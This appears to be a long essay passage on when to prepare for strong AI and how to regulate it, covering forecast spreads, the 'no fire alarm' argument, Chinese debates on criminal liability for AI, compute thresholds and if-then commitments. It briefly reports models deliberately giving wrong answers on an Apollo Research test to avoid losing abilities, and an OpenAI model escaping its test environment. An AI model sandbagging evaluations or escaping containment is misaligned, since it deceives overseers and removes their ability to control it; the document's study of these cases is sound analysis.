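The asteroid and alien analogies assume a known arrival date, but nobody knows when strong AI will arrive. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) addressed this difficulty in "Is Concern Premature?", a short section of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the organisation that is now MIRI. They conceded that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades, but argued that nobody could rule out unforeseen advances either. Researchers had underestimated the problem ever since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, but by 2010 they had better algorithms, faster hardware, enormous datasets and more money than their predecessors. Given the stakes, Yudkowsky and colleagues thought safety plans should allow for AI arriving in the medium term. Their argument depends only on a reasonable chance of early arrival, so it can hold even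 if the median estimate is far away.

### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard takes 15 years to devise, agree on and put into effect, and the median forecast for strong AI is 50 years, so that it is as likely to come before then as after. The gap between the two figures is 35 years, but whether it is safe to wait depends on how the forecast spreads the probability over the years before and after the median.

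One simple forecast gives strong AI the same chance of arriving every year. If the median arrival time is 50 years, that yearly chance is about 1.4 per cent, and the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/50). If work on the safeguard starts today, it is ready in year 15, and the probability that strong AI arrives first is 1 − 2^(−0.3), or 19 per cent. If work starts in ten years, the safeguard is ready in year 25, and the probability rises to 1 − 2^(−0.5), or 29 per cent.

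Another forecast might follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 50 years and a standard deviation of 10. About two thirds of the probability lies between years 40 and 60. Both figures fall below 1 per cent, and a ten-year delay would do almost no harm.

| Forecast for strong AI | Chance it beats a 15-year safeguard, work starting now | Same, work starting in ten years |
|---|---|---|
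| Constant yearly chance, median 50 years | 19% | 29% |
| Constant yearly chance, median 100 years | 10% | 16% |
| Bell curve, mean 50 years, standard deviation 20 | 4% | 11% |
| Bell curve, mean 50 years, standard deviation 10 | 0.02% | 0.6% |

If the yearly chance of strong AI arriving is constant, doubling the median still leaves a one in ten risk that it arrives before the safeguard is ready. Keeping the median at 50 years but narrowing the forecast nearly eliminates that risk. The argument for starting now therefore depends on the forecast's spread rather than its median, at least while the lead time is fairly short. If the safeguard took 35 years, even the narrow bell curve would give a risk of 7 per cent for a start today and 31 per cent for a start in ten years.

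If the yearly chance of strong AI is constant, someone who waits ten years without seeing it still faces a median 50 years away and a 19 per cent risk if they start at once. Because waiting doesn't bring the median closer, a person who resolved to wait until it did would still be waiting when strong AI arrived.

The narrow bell curve suits a project whose length people roughly know, such as a tunnel, while a constant chance better suits a search in which nobody knows how many ideas are missing. Published forecasts look more like the constant chance. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median for AI that transforms the world, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. A bell curve with its median twelve years away and a tenth of its probability beyond a hundred years would also put a good deal of its probability in the past.

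Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but he still rejects waiting. In the essay he compared a minister who picks a convenient date for AGI from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year. The mayor isn't entitled to plan for no eruption just because the experts also find that outcome credible.

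### Waiting for an alarm

A more patient plan is to watch for signs and start when strong AI is clearly near. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that there will be no sign people can agree to act on. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. A student alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent.

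On Yudkowsky's account, each student tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees calm people. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected the signs of AGI to be like the smoke, because someone could always explain them away.

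Yudkowsky also thought experts would see little sign of strong AI until shortly before it arrived. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one three years later. Yudkowsky grants that he chose these cases, and that anyone could collect inventions that really were fifty years away when someone said so. But he argues that "fifty years" often means the speaker doesn't see how to do the thing, which can be just as true two years before someone does it.

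At a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other doubted that any program would reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60 per cent, and within a few months one reached about 70, still below the predicted limit but much closer to it. Yudkowsky concluded that people who can rule out so little over two years should not be confident about decades. In terms of the worked example, he was arguing for a wide spread.

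Nine years later, much of this looks right. Language models now do transfer learning, one of the signs researchers gave the White House, yet forecasters still disagree by more than a decade about what comes next. But Yudkowsky seems to go too far when he writes that people will never, before the end, be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid or frightened. Christiano now gives such warnings while sitting on OpenAI's board.

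### What is worth doing early

An early start can also waste a lot of effort. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), called the problem nearsightedness, because it is hard to see what form a distant threat will take. A researcher might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of AI mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

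Other kinds of work gain from an early start. If a whole field is heading the wrong way, correcting it sooner helps more. Training, like a university degree, is useful for all the years that remain. Recruits can recruit others, and Ord suggested that one early hour of recruiting might yield a hundred hours of work later. He estimated that using early effort for growth or better direction brings perhaps a tenfold gain. Like the figure for nearsightedness, this is a guess not based on data.

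Ord's remaining reason for starting early is what he calls serial depth. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many people they hire. If a safeguard needs a long chain of discoveries, each depending on the one before, adding researchers late can't make up for lost years. This would be the best reason to begin technical work early, but Ord was least sure of it. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

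Yudkowsky and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2010. They expected it to become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as AI came closer, so they favoured early work whose benefits would compound.

Ord's advice for 2014 depended heavily on his forecast. He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, so he wanted the first decade to go mainly to direction, skills and growth, with more of the specific research in later decades. When that decade ended in 2024, people who followed the plan had only three or four years left for the specific research if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 or 2028, or fourteen on Ord's current median.

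Slow projects can still make sense when strong AI may be near. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving in that time. The book therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the expected value it would otherwise have had. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, a phrase Ord didn't understand. Hundreds of people now work in the field, and governments compete for them. One field is weak evidence about lead times, but training the people who might advise on a law took most of a decade, and agreeing on a law comes after that. A guess of 15 years for the whole process is not obviously too long.

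### Will warnings come soon enough?

The economist Robin Hanson has made the most thorough case for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that people will know more about AI later and will have more resources then if they save now, so they should put off the work unless someone shows that this problem is an exception. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war or privacy from the police. He said it makes sense to build a field shortly before anyone needs it, but it is crazy to do so a thousand years ahead.

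Hanson accepts the lead-time argument only if strong AI could appear all at once. In that case, an average wait of two centuries would mean a half per cent chance of arrival next year, which he called "pretty high" and a reason to do something now. Over a 15-year lead time, the chance is about 7 per cent. But he doubts that technology works like that. In every academic field, he said, the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives of each period improved in a long run of mostly small steps. If AI also advances in small steps, the wait might be 10 per cent shorter or longer than expected, with hardly any chance that strong AI would arrive much earlier.

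So Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agree about the arithmetic and disagree about the spread of possible dates. They also drew different lessons from similar evidence. In a survey that Yudkowsky cites, researchers put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. For machines taking over every occupation, the figure was 121 years. Yudkowsky inferred that the respondents couldn't estimate what they were asked to estimate. Hanson pointed to a gap of this kind as a reason to distrust the shorter dates.

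Knowing that AI advances in small steps helps predict when it will reach human level only if we also know how many steps remain. Hanson conceded that nobody had a good sense of how much research human-level AI would take. He relied instead on experienced researchers, who felt that they weren't close, and he put human-level AI at least a century away. Progress could have been as gradual as he said and still have reached human-level AI much sooner.

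In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson argued that the possibility of "foom" would justify early work by society as a whole. In this scenario, one small team's AI improves itself so fast that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world together. Without foom, he expected law, competition, social norms and politics to restrain a rogue AI much as they restrain a rogue company. He granted one other motive for early work, a wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one, but he thought such control very hard to achieve and not obviously worth it.

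Hanson's argument is a good reply to people who assume foom without arguing for it, but it leaves out how long the institutions on his list take to act. Legislators need years to pass a law, and officials need more years to learn how to enforce it. A slow takeoff gives society a second chance only if it takes longer than both steps.

Supporters of early action should take seriously Hanson's further worry that if many people raise the alarm long before the danger is acute, the public may learn to dismiss it as scaremongering, even when the danger is near. He was still making the case for delay in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). Ord, who disagrees with him about waiting, expects something similar to happen in 2027, a year that many people took as a firm prediction and that may pass without incident. People put up with false fire alarms because leaving a building takes only ten minutes. They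 would probably be slower to forgive a false alarm that stopped a field of research, because it would be far more disruptive.

### How small a chance is enough?

If an unlikely catastrophe is sufficient reason to act, anyone who can imagine a bad enough one can demand almost anything. This objection underlies Liu Yanhong's question about laws for aliens and Iron Man.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, answered that cities build for earthquakes that probably won't come, and that there is more than a small chance of AGI. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argued more generally that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle flights, but engineers told Richard Feynman after the *Challenger* explosion that the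 risk was about one in 100. Price offered commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species.

One chance in 10 million of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, so it isn't absurd to care about that risk. Price's rule is a demanding but workable test of what deserves study. But nobody could show that an ambitious research project's risk falls below such a limit, so using the rule to decide what researchers may do would stop nearly everything.

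The lead-time argument doesn't depend on chances that small when the forecast is wide. The 19 per cent in the worked example is the chance that strong AI arrives before the safeguard, not the chance of catastrophe. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5 per cent chance of leading to outcomes such as human extinction. If we generously assume that the safeguard would remove all of that danger, ten years of delay add about half a percentage point, or one in 190, to the chance of catastrophe. With the narrow bell curve, they add about one in 3,300.

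Both figures are far above Price's limit, so someone who adopts that limit must start now under either forecast. The objection is strong here, because very small chances exist on the other side too. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought advanced AI might help people eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war, so slowing it down also carries some chance of disaster. One in 190 is large enough to argue about, but people can usually offset a chance of one in 10 million by imagining a similar chance on the other side.

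### Do distant risks crowd out present ones?

In 2023 an editorial in Nature told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The complaint is that worry about strong AI takes attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, observed that this depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Alarm about extinction might lead people to take AI's effects more seriously in general, which could increase attention to present harms. He cited a study by Grunewald, which indicated that attention and resources for AI ethics grew in 2023 after two widely publicised open letters about extreme risks. Too much else happened that year to conclude that the letters caused the growth.

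Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

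The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller rise could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Whatever they had read, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

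One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.051). In the third experiment, which repeated the question with more people, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within the range of chance. A strong distraction effect would probably have shown up again.

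These experiments are good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people care less about another. They can't settle whether a government does less about present harms because it is busy with distant ones, since a participant can give every danger a high score but a government has to divide a limited budget among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, raises the same doubt about funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers what political leaders focus on and concludes that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported.

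For people who want early rules, the public ignoring warnings about extinction may be a more serious problem than the public being distracted by them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that these warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, while concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Warnings that move so few people are unlikely to distract many or to get a law passed.

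Price asked why people shouldn't attend to both kinds of risk. He argued that anyone who governs AI will have to deal with both, and that decisions about today's systems may limit later choices. He accepted that time and money are short, but took this as a reason for the two groups to work together and avoid narrow specialisation. His argument is convincing for measures that address both kinds of risk, such as outside testing or accident reports, but less so for a halt to strong AI research, which wouldn't help someone who has just been refused a loan by a biased program.

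### Preparing and restricting

The people who made the lead-time argument mostly wanted research. Russell wanted AI researchers to abandon the standard design, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. Yudkowsky's essay called for work on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims that people intend. In 2010 he and his colleagues considered global restrictions but doubted that anyone could enforce a strict treaty, given the benefits of AI and the advantage a country would gain by breaking the treaty. A reader could accept every step of the lead-time argument and still oppose any limit on what researchers may do.

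People can delay strong AI, just as a keeper can decide not to raise the tiger cub, but the alien analogy obscures this because nobody on Earth can delay the aliens. In the worked example, a restriction that halved the yearly chance of arrival would cut the risk from 19 to 10 per cent. A larger safety effort that halved the lead time to seven and a half years would have the same effect, so the choice between them depends on their drawbacks and whether they would work. Hiring more safety researchers hinders nobody, while a restriction is a burden from its first day, perhaps decades before the danger. But if the obstacle is serial depth (steps that must be done in order), hiring more people won't halve the lead time, and slowing AI down may be the only way to gain those years.

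Governments would need time to draft restrictions, agree on them and train inspectors, so someone who thinks a limit might be necessary in twenty years has a reason to start designing it now, even if they don't want it in force yet. Such a law would need a trigger to bring it into force and, judging by Yudkowsky's argument, people will dispute every sign that it is time. One of his readers pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood, and suggested that a somewhat arbitrary milestone could work if people trained themselves to respond to it. Legislators would then have to define that milestone years in advance, for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

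## Can workable rules be written before the technology exists?

David Collingridge described the difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it and changing it is slow and costly. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) links the dilemma to the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law.

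*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the polluted air or the lead in petrol. These effects are now obvious but hard to undo.

Collingridge thought better forecasting would never solve this problem, so he recommended decisions whose mistakes show up quickly, do little damage and cost little to reverse. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and nobody in 1908 could have said how much to spend on monitoring air pollution. So even Collingridge's remedy needs some forecasting. But Croy adds that ignorance comes in degrees. In 1990, people could foresee the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of petrol cars. An early rule may therefore work if it depends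 only on what people already know when they write it.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well over the past forty years, which is a better record than the dilemma suggests. New machines often do harm in familiar ways. Regulators who understand a pollutant, for example, can limit it whatever emits it. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, has done far less harm than people feared, partly because competent organisations run a fairly small number of plants.

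The same article counts diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest things to regulate, which would make rules for strong AI difficult to draft. But it counts risks from scientific research among the easier things to regulate, compared with risks from technology already in use. A dangerous training experiment in a laboratory would have features of both the harder and the easier cases.

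### Laws for aliens and emperors

Liu Yanhong, who asked whether lawyers should also draft rules for aliens, turned the objection into a legal argument in the journal Oriental Law in 2019. Liu argued that law exists to settle disputes, and nobody has disputes with a machine that doesn't exist. Even the wisest emperors of the Qin and Han dynasties would not have written a law against drunk driving of motor vehicles, Liu wrote, because their age had no need of one, not because they lacked imagination.

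The example supports the argument less than it seems to, because the emperors' subjects had both wine and chariots. In 1872 the British Parliament made it an offence to be drunk in charge of a carriage, horse, cattle or steam engine on a highway. Karl Benz built his first car more than a decade later, and the law then covered cars as carriages. Parliament could write a rule that fitted cars without knowing anything about petrol engines, because the rule was about drunk people in charge of dangerous things.

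Liu Yanhong also asked why strong AI would accept a scheme that today's jurists drew up if it is more intelligent than people, has a will of its own and can act freely. By then, Liu Yanhong wrote, AI would be considering how to make laws for humans. This argument is harder to answer than the previous one.

This is a good reason not to address laws to the machine, but it doesn't rule out regulating its makers, who have to act before the machine exists and can still obey the law. Liu Yanhong partly accepts this, pointing out that technical standards for developers and users could achieve everything other scholars hoped to achieve by punishing robots.

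Those scholars were the article's main target. Liu Yanhong complained that they saw AI everywhere, even in cash machines, which China had used since 1987. Others had treated Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017, as a challenge to the legal idea of a person. Liu Yanhong called the grant of citizenship a publicity stunt by a country that did not yet let women drive alone.

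### Putting the machine on trial

Liu Xianquan, a specialist in criminal law in Shanghai, argued for looking ahead in a 2019 paper, which appeared in Japanese as *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in Criminal Responsibility in the Age of AI"). Liu's defence begins with the question of whom jurists should believe. Liu noted that Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI might destroy humanity, was a famous physicist, not a novelist or a shaman, and that Robin Li, the head of Baidu, had profits to protect when he denied the danger.

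The appeal to Hawking is a weak start because he was not an AI researcher, and many people who were disagreed with him. Liu Xianquan knew that scientists were divided and relied instead on a wager. If jurists prepare for strong AI and it never comes, they have worried for nothing, but if it comes and they haven't prepared, people will have no time to react. Liu Xianquan doesn't estimate how likely the danger is or what the preparations would cost. Without those estimates, the same wager would justify preparing for Liu Yanhong's aliens.

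A better reason to regulate early is that technology changes daily but criminal law takes a long time to make, and once robots act on their own will, people may no longer be able to regulate them. This is the lead-time argument again, and it doesn't depend on trusting Hawking.

Liu Xianquan's main proposal, however, was to make strong AI itself criminally responsible. In Chinese law, criminal responsibility depends on the ability to understand and control one's actions, and a robot with its own consciousness and will would have both abilities. China's 1979 criminal code did not cover organisations, partly because nobody can imprison or execute an organisation. Legislators later solved that problem with fines, and the 1997 code included organisations. Liu concluded that legislators could invent suitable punishments for machines too.

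A court could delete the data that a machine needs to commit its crime, which Liu Xianquan compares to cutting off a murderer's hands. It could also rewrite the program so that people regain control, or delete the program entirely as a death penalty. Robots with bodies could also face confinement and moral re-education. The paper estimates that a cash machine is 10 to 30 per cent human, today's AI 50 to 70 per cent and strong AI at least 90 per cent. It gives no method for these figures, and they don't seem to support its argument.

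Liu Yanhong replied that repair shops delete data and reinstall programs every day without convicting anyone. Ye Liangfang compared the idea to the animal trials of medieval and early modern Europe. Historians have found more than two hundred, including the 1522 trial of rats at Autun for eating barley. A conviction could not have taught those rats, or any others, anything. Ye expects the same of machines, which don't enjoy crime or suffer from punishment.

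Liu Renwen raised the most damaging objection in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属*, a paper on AI and criminal liability. Liu Renwen asked who would delete a machine that had escaped human control and might wipe people out, and why, if rewriting its program would make it safe, its designers hadn't written it that way. Liu Xianquan had warned that people might lose control once strong AI arrived, yet the proposed punishments would apply only after it had arrived.

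Liu Renwen, though, disputes Liu Yanhong's view directly in the paper, insisting that AI poses a real problem for criminal law. Both cite a 2015 accident in which a robot at a Volkswagen factory in Germany pressed a technician against a metal plate and killed him. Liu Yanhong says the robot was an ordinary automatic machine, no more intelligent than a kitchen knife. Liu Renwen lists the accident with fatal crashes of a Tesla and an Uber car as proof that the risk is real. Liu Yanhong is probably right about the robot, but a safety inspector could order a barrier around it without deciding whether it was intelligent.

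Liu Renwen's proposal is closer to the inspector's approach. If evidence shows that a particular AI has seriously harmed people and will continue to do so, a court should hear technical experts and then order measures to remove the danger, without having to find the machine guilty or conscious. This is much more workable than a robot trial, but it applies only after serious harm has happened and only if the authorities can reach the machine.

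Liu Xianquan and Ye disagreed about punishing machines but agreed on much about regulating people. Liu wanted legislators to start by vetting developers and the content of their research, settling who is liable when a driverless car crashes, and protecting personal data. Ye wanted them to divide duties of care among a car's designers, makers, sellers, buyers and users. Ye thinks strong AI with a mind is impossible, but accepts that AI needs some forbidden areas, just as scientists may clone sheep but not people.

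### Electronic persons and review boards

Liu Xianquan cited as a precedent a 2016 draft in the European Parliament that would give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". Parliament adopted a version in February 2017, in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long term, the new status, which would make robots pay for damage they cause. It is sensible to settle who pays when no single person is clearly at fault, but insurance can do that without making the robot a person.

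Parliament's proposed definition of a smart robot also required at least a minor physical body. A language model on a server has none, so the definition would have excluded the most important AI of the next decade. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, and in 2020 Parliament itself rejected legal personality for AI. Other parts of the resolution are still useful. It proposed ethics committees for research and a "black box" to record what an advanced robot did and why. Investigators still want such records, whether or not the AI has a body.

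Consciousness has also turned out to be a poor target for regulation. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment caused trouble because it had a goal, skill at attacking computers and a way onto the internet. People could see that the test was badly contained without knowing whether the model was conscious. A law that covered only machines with a will of their own, in Liu Xianquan's sense, would not have applied.

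English-language writers had mostly proposed rules for researchers instead. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed their ideas. Yampolskiy and a co-author had suggested boards like those that review medical and social research at universities. A board that found a project was related to AGI could supervise it, limit its funding or ban it. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid any research posing an undue risk to human survival. Others wanted researchers to give up work on AGI.

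All these proposals need someone to recognise the dangerous project. Ben Goertzel and a co-author, whom the survey cites, pointed out that no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI and that attempts to draw one had failed. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that made today's language models practical, illustrates the problem. It reported tests on translation from English into German and French. A board looking for AGI would almost certainly have approved the work, and probably quickly.

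Grant Wilson's proposal for an international treaty avoided defining AGI in advance. A body of experts would decide whether some line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern", and states would then have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. This rule could have covered language models. But in 2009 and 2016 the leading experts were not very concerned, so a treaty that relied on their judgement would probably not have required states to act.

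John McGinnis wanted governments to fund safe AI rather than regulate AI at all. Badly aimed funding does less harm than badly aimed regulation, but governments would still need to know what to fund, and Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that nobody knew which kinds of progress to speed up. Better computer networks, for example, might resist attack better, or they might help a dangerous AI spread. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in the end, mainly because they feared an arms race, but they admitted that "the most effective regulatory approach remains unclear".

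Goertzel and his co-author also suggested that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made it obvious to everyone that AGI was possible. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, came fairly close. The Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act sorted AI by its uses, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In December 2023, negotiators agreed to a large extension of the draft that included special duties for the most powerful models.

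### Counting operations

Those duties depend mainly on the number of additions and multiplications needed to train a model, which developers can estimate before they start. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 of these operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26, and later state laws in the United States use the same figure.

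Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10^18 a second, so they need about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and 290 days to reach 10^26. Computing on this scale takes deliberate effort and a large facility. Inspectors can count the chips and read the electricity bills without a theory of consciousness.

McGinnis and James Miller, cited in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, argued that AGI would need much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and would be much easier to hide. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that cutting-edge research might need investments large enough for outsiders to notice. So far it has, and training is concentrated in a few large data centres, which gives regulators something like the advantage they have with nuclear plants.

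The thresholds have worked less well as measures of danger. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 with 37 billion parameters active at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard approximation of training compute multiplies these two numbers and then multiplies the result by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Yet in January 2025 a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several difficult tests.

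Better methods keep lowering the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this number had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10^24 three years later (36 ÷ 8 = 4.5 halvings, a factor of 23). Their estimate ranges from five to fourteen months, so the factor could be anywhere from 6 to about 150. Anywhere in that range, the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

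A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. Only a few models had passed 10^25 operations when negotiators agreed on the AI Act, but by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI counted more than thirty. And performance no longer depends only on training, because models such as o1 do better when they use more computing power to answer a question.

The AI Act allows for some of this. The Commission can change the threshold, designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, and hear a company's argument that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold. The number was always a guess, but officials can correct it without passing a new law, which Collingridge would probably have approved of. The threshold works reasonably well for choosing which companies must answer questions, but badly for identifying which models are dangerous.

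### Promises with a trigger

If-then commitments are meant to measure the danger directly. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the term in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If tests show that a model can do this, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model until they are. People who disagree about whether or when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set such thresholds.

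A conditional rule answers part of the complaint about premature regulation, since its safeguards impose little burden until the danger is near. It also supplies the trigger that a law prepared in advance would need. Its usefulness then depends largely on whether anyone can tell when the condition has been met. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic interpreted an unclear result cautiously, but a company under more pressure could have concluded from the same result that the model had not crossed the threshold.

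A model may also fail a test on purpose, as Jiang Xiaoyuan worried in Shanghai. In December 2024, researchers at Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test and documents indicating that a high score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately gave wrong answers. The researchers had set up the incentive, so the result doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary tests. But a rule that imposes restrictions when a model scores well creates the same incentive.

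An if-then commitment also depends on someone having anticipated the condition that triggers it. Developers wrote thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks because they could already describe those dangers. They can't write a threshold for a harm that nobody has described, and Collingridge's dilemma remains strongest for such harms.

Reporting requirements need less foresight. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the models from theft. Officials could learn from the answers without first deciding which dangers to look for. Accident reports can also reveal dangers that nobody had listed. The order's weakness was political. It was easy to correct, as Collingridge recommended, but rules that are easy to correct are also easy to abolish, and President Trump revoked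 it in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### How much evidence is enough?

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden leap in what AI can do may leave society unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the risk.

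This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the danger of waiting is different. Collingridge feared that people would come to depend on a technology and find it expensive to change. A government that regulates cars too late, for example, can still clean up the exhaust. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that such late success depends on nature not collapsing in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues feared that the time between seeing the danger and suffering it might be too short for any response.

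They suggested early-warning systems, and measures that take effect when new evidence appears. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell went further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argued that a high standard of evidence is not neutral, because companies control much of the information and can choose what to study and disclose. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more research while evidence of harm accumulated. They therefore argued that governments that want evidence-based policy should first require companies to produce evidence, through registration, documentation, outside access and incident reports.

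This argument is convincing for a duty to report. A legislator who says nobody yet knows enough to regulate AI has a good reason to support such a duty, since reports would help supply the missing evidence. The argument gives much less support to a halt or a licence, because a government can need more information about a laboratory without yet having grounds to close it.

Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Zhejiang University, distrusts rules that start from a list of possible harms. In the June 2026 issue of Twenty-First Century, a journal of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Sun argues that people treat bias, unemployment, loss of privacy and superintelligence as if they would all happen together. Sun calls this a conjunction fallacy, because several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them is to occur.

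The risks on a list are unlikely to all occur, but that is a weak argument against writing rules for them. If five independent risks each have a 20 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that all five will occur is only about 0.03 per cent, but the chance that at least one will is 67 per cent. Legislators can plan for every risk on a list without expecting them all, just as a household can insure against fire and theft without expecting both. A list can still be a poor basis for law if it leaves out the danger that occurs, and the debates about robot bodies show how easily that happens.

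Sun would replace the list with three questions: how much the system can do, how good its judgement is, and what task people have given it. The worst risks come from systems that can do a great deal but judge badly, especially in medicine or the courts. Since nobody can look inside a machine and see whether it understands, Sun would test judgement through observable behaviour, such as whether the system reasons, explains itself, applies what it has learned to new settings and corrects its own errors. A medical AI should explain its diagnosis and still work on patients from a different hospital. Rules would change as AI matured, from a stage where ability and judgement are both weak to one where the two are combined.

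This is a better way to regulate something unfamiliar than asking whether it has a mind. Sun argues that the AI Act, by sorting systems mainly by use, may restrict immature AI too much and highly autonomous AI too little. That criticism fits the original draft well but is less fair to the final law, whose threshold for general-purpose models is a crude attempt to judge their ability before anyone knows how they will be used.

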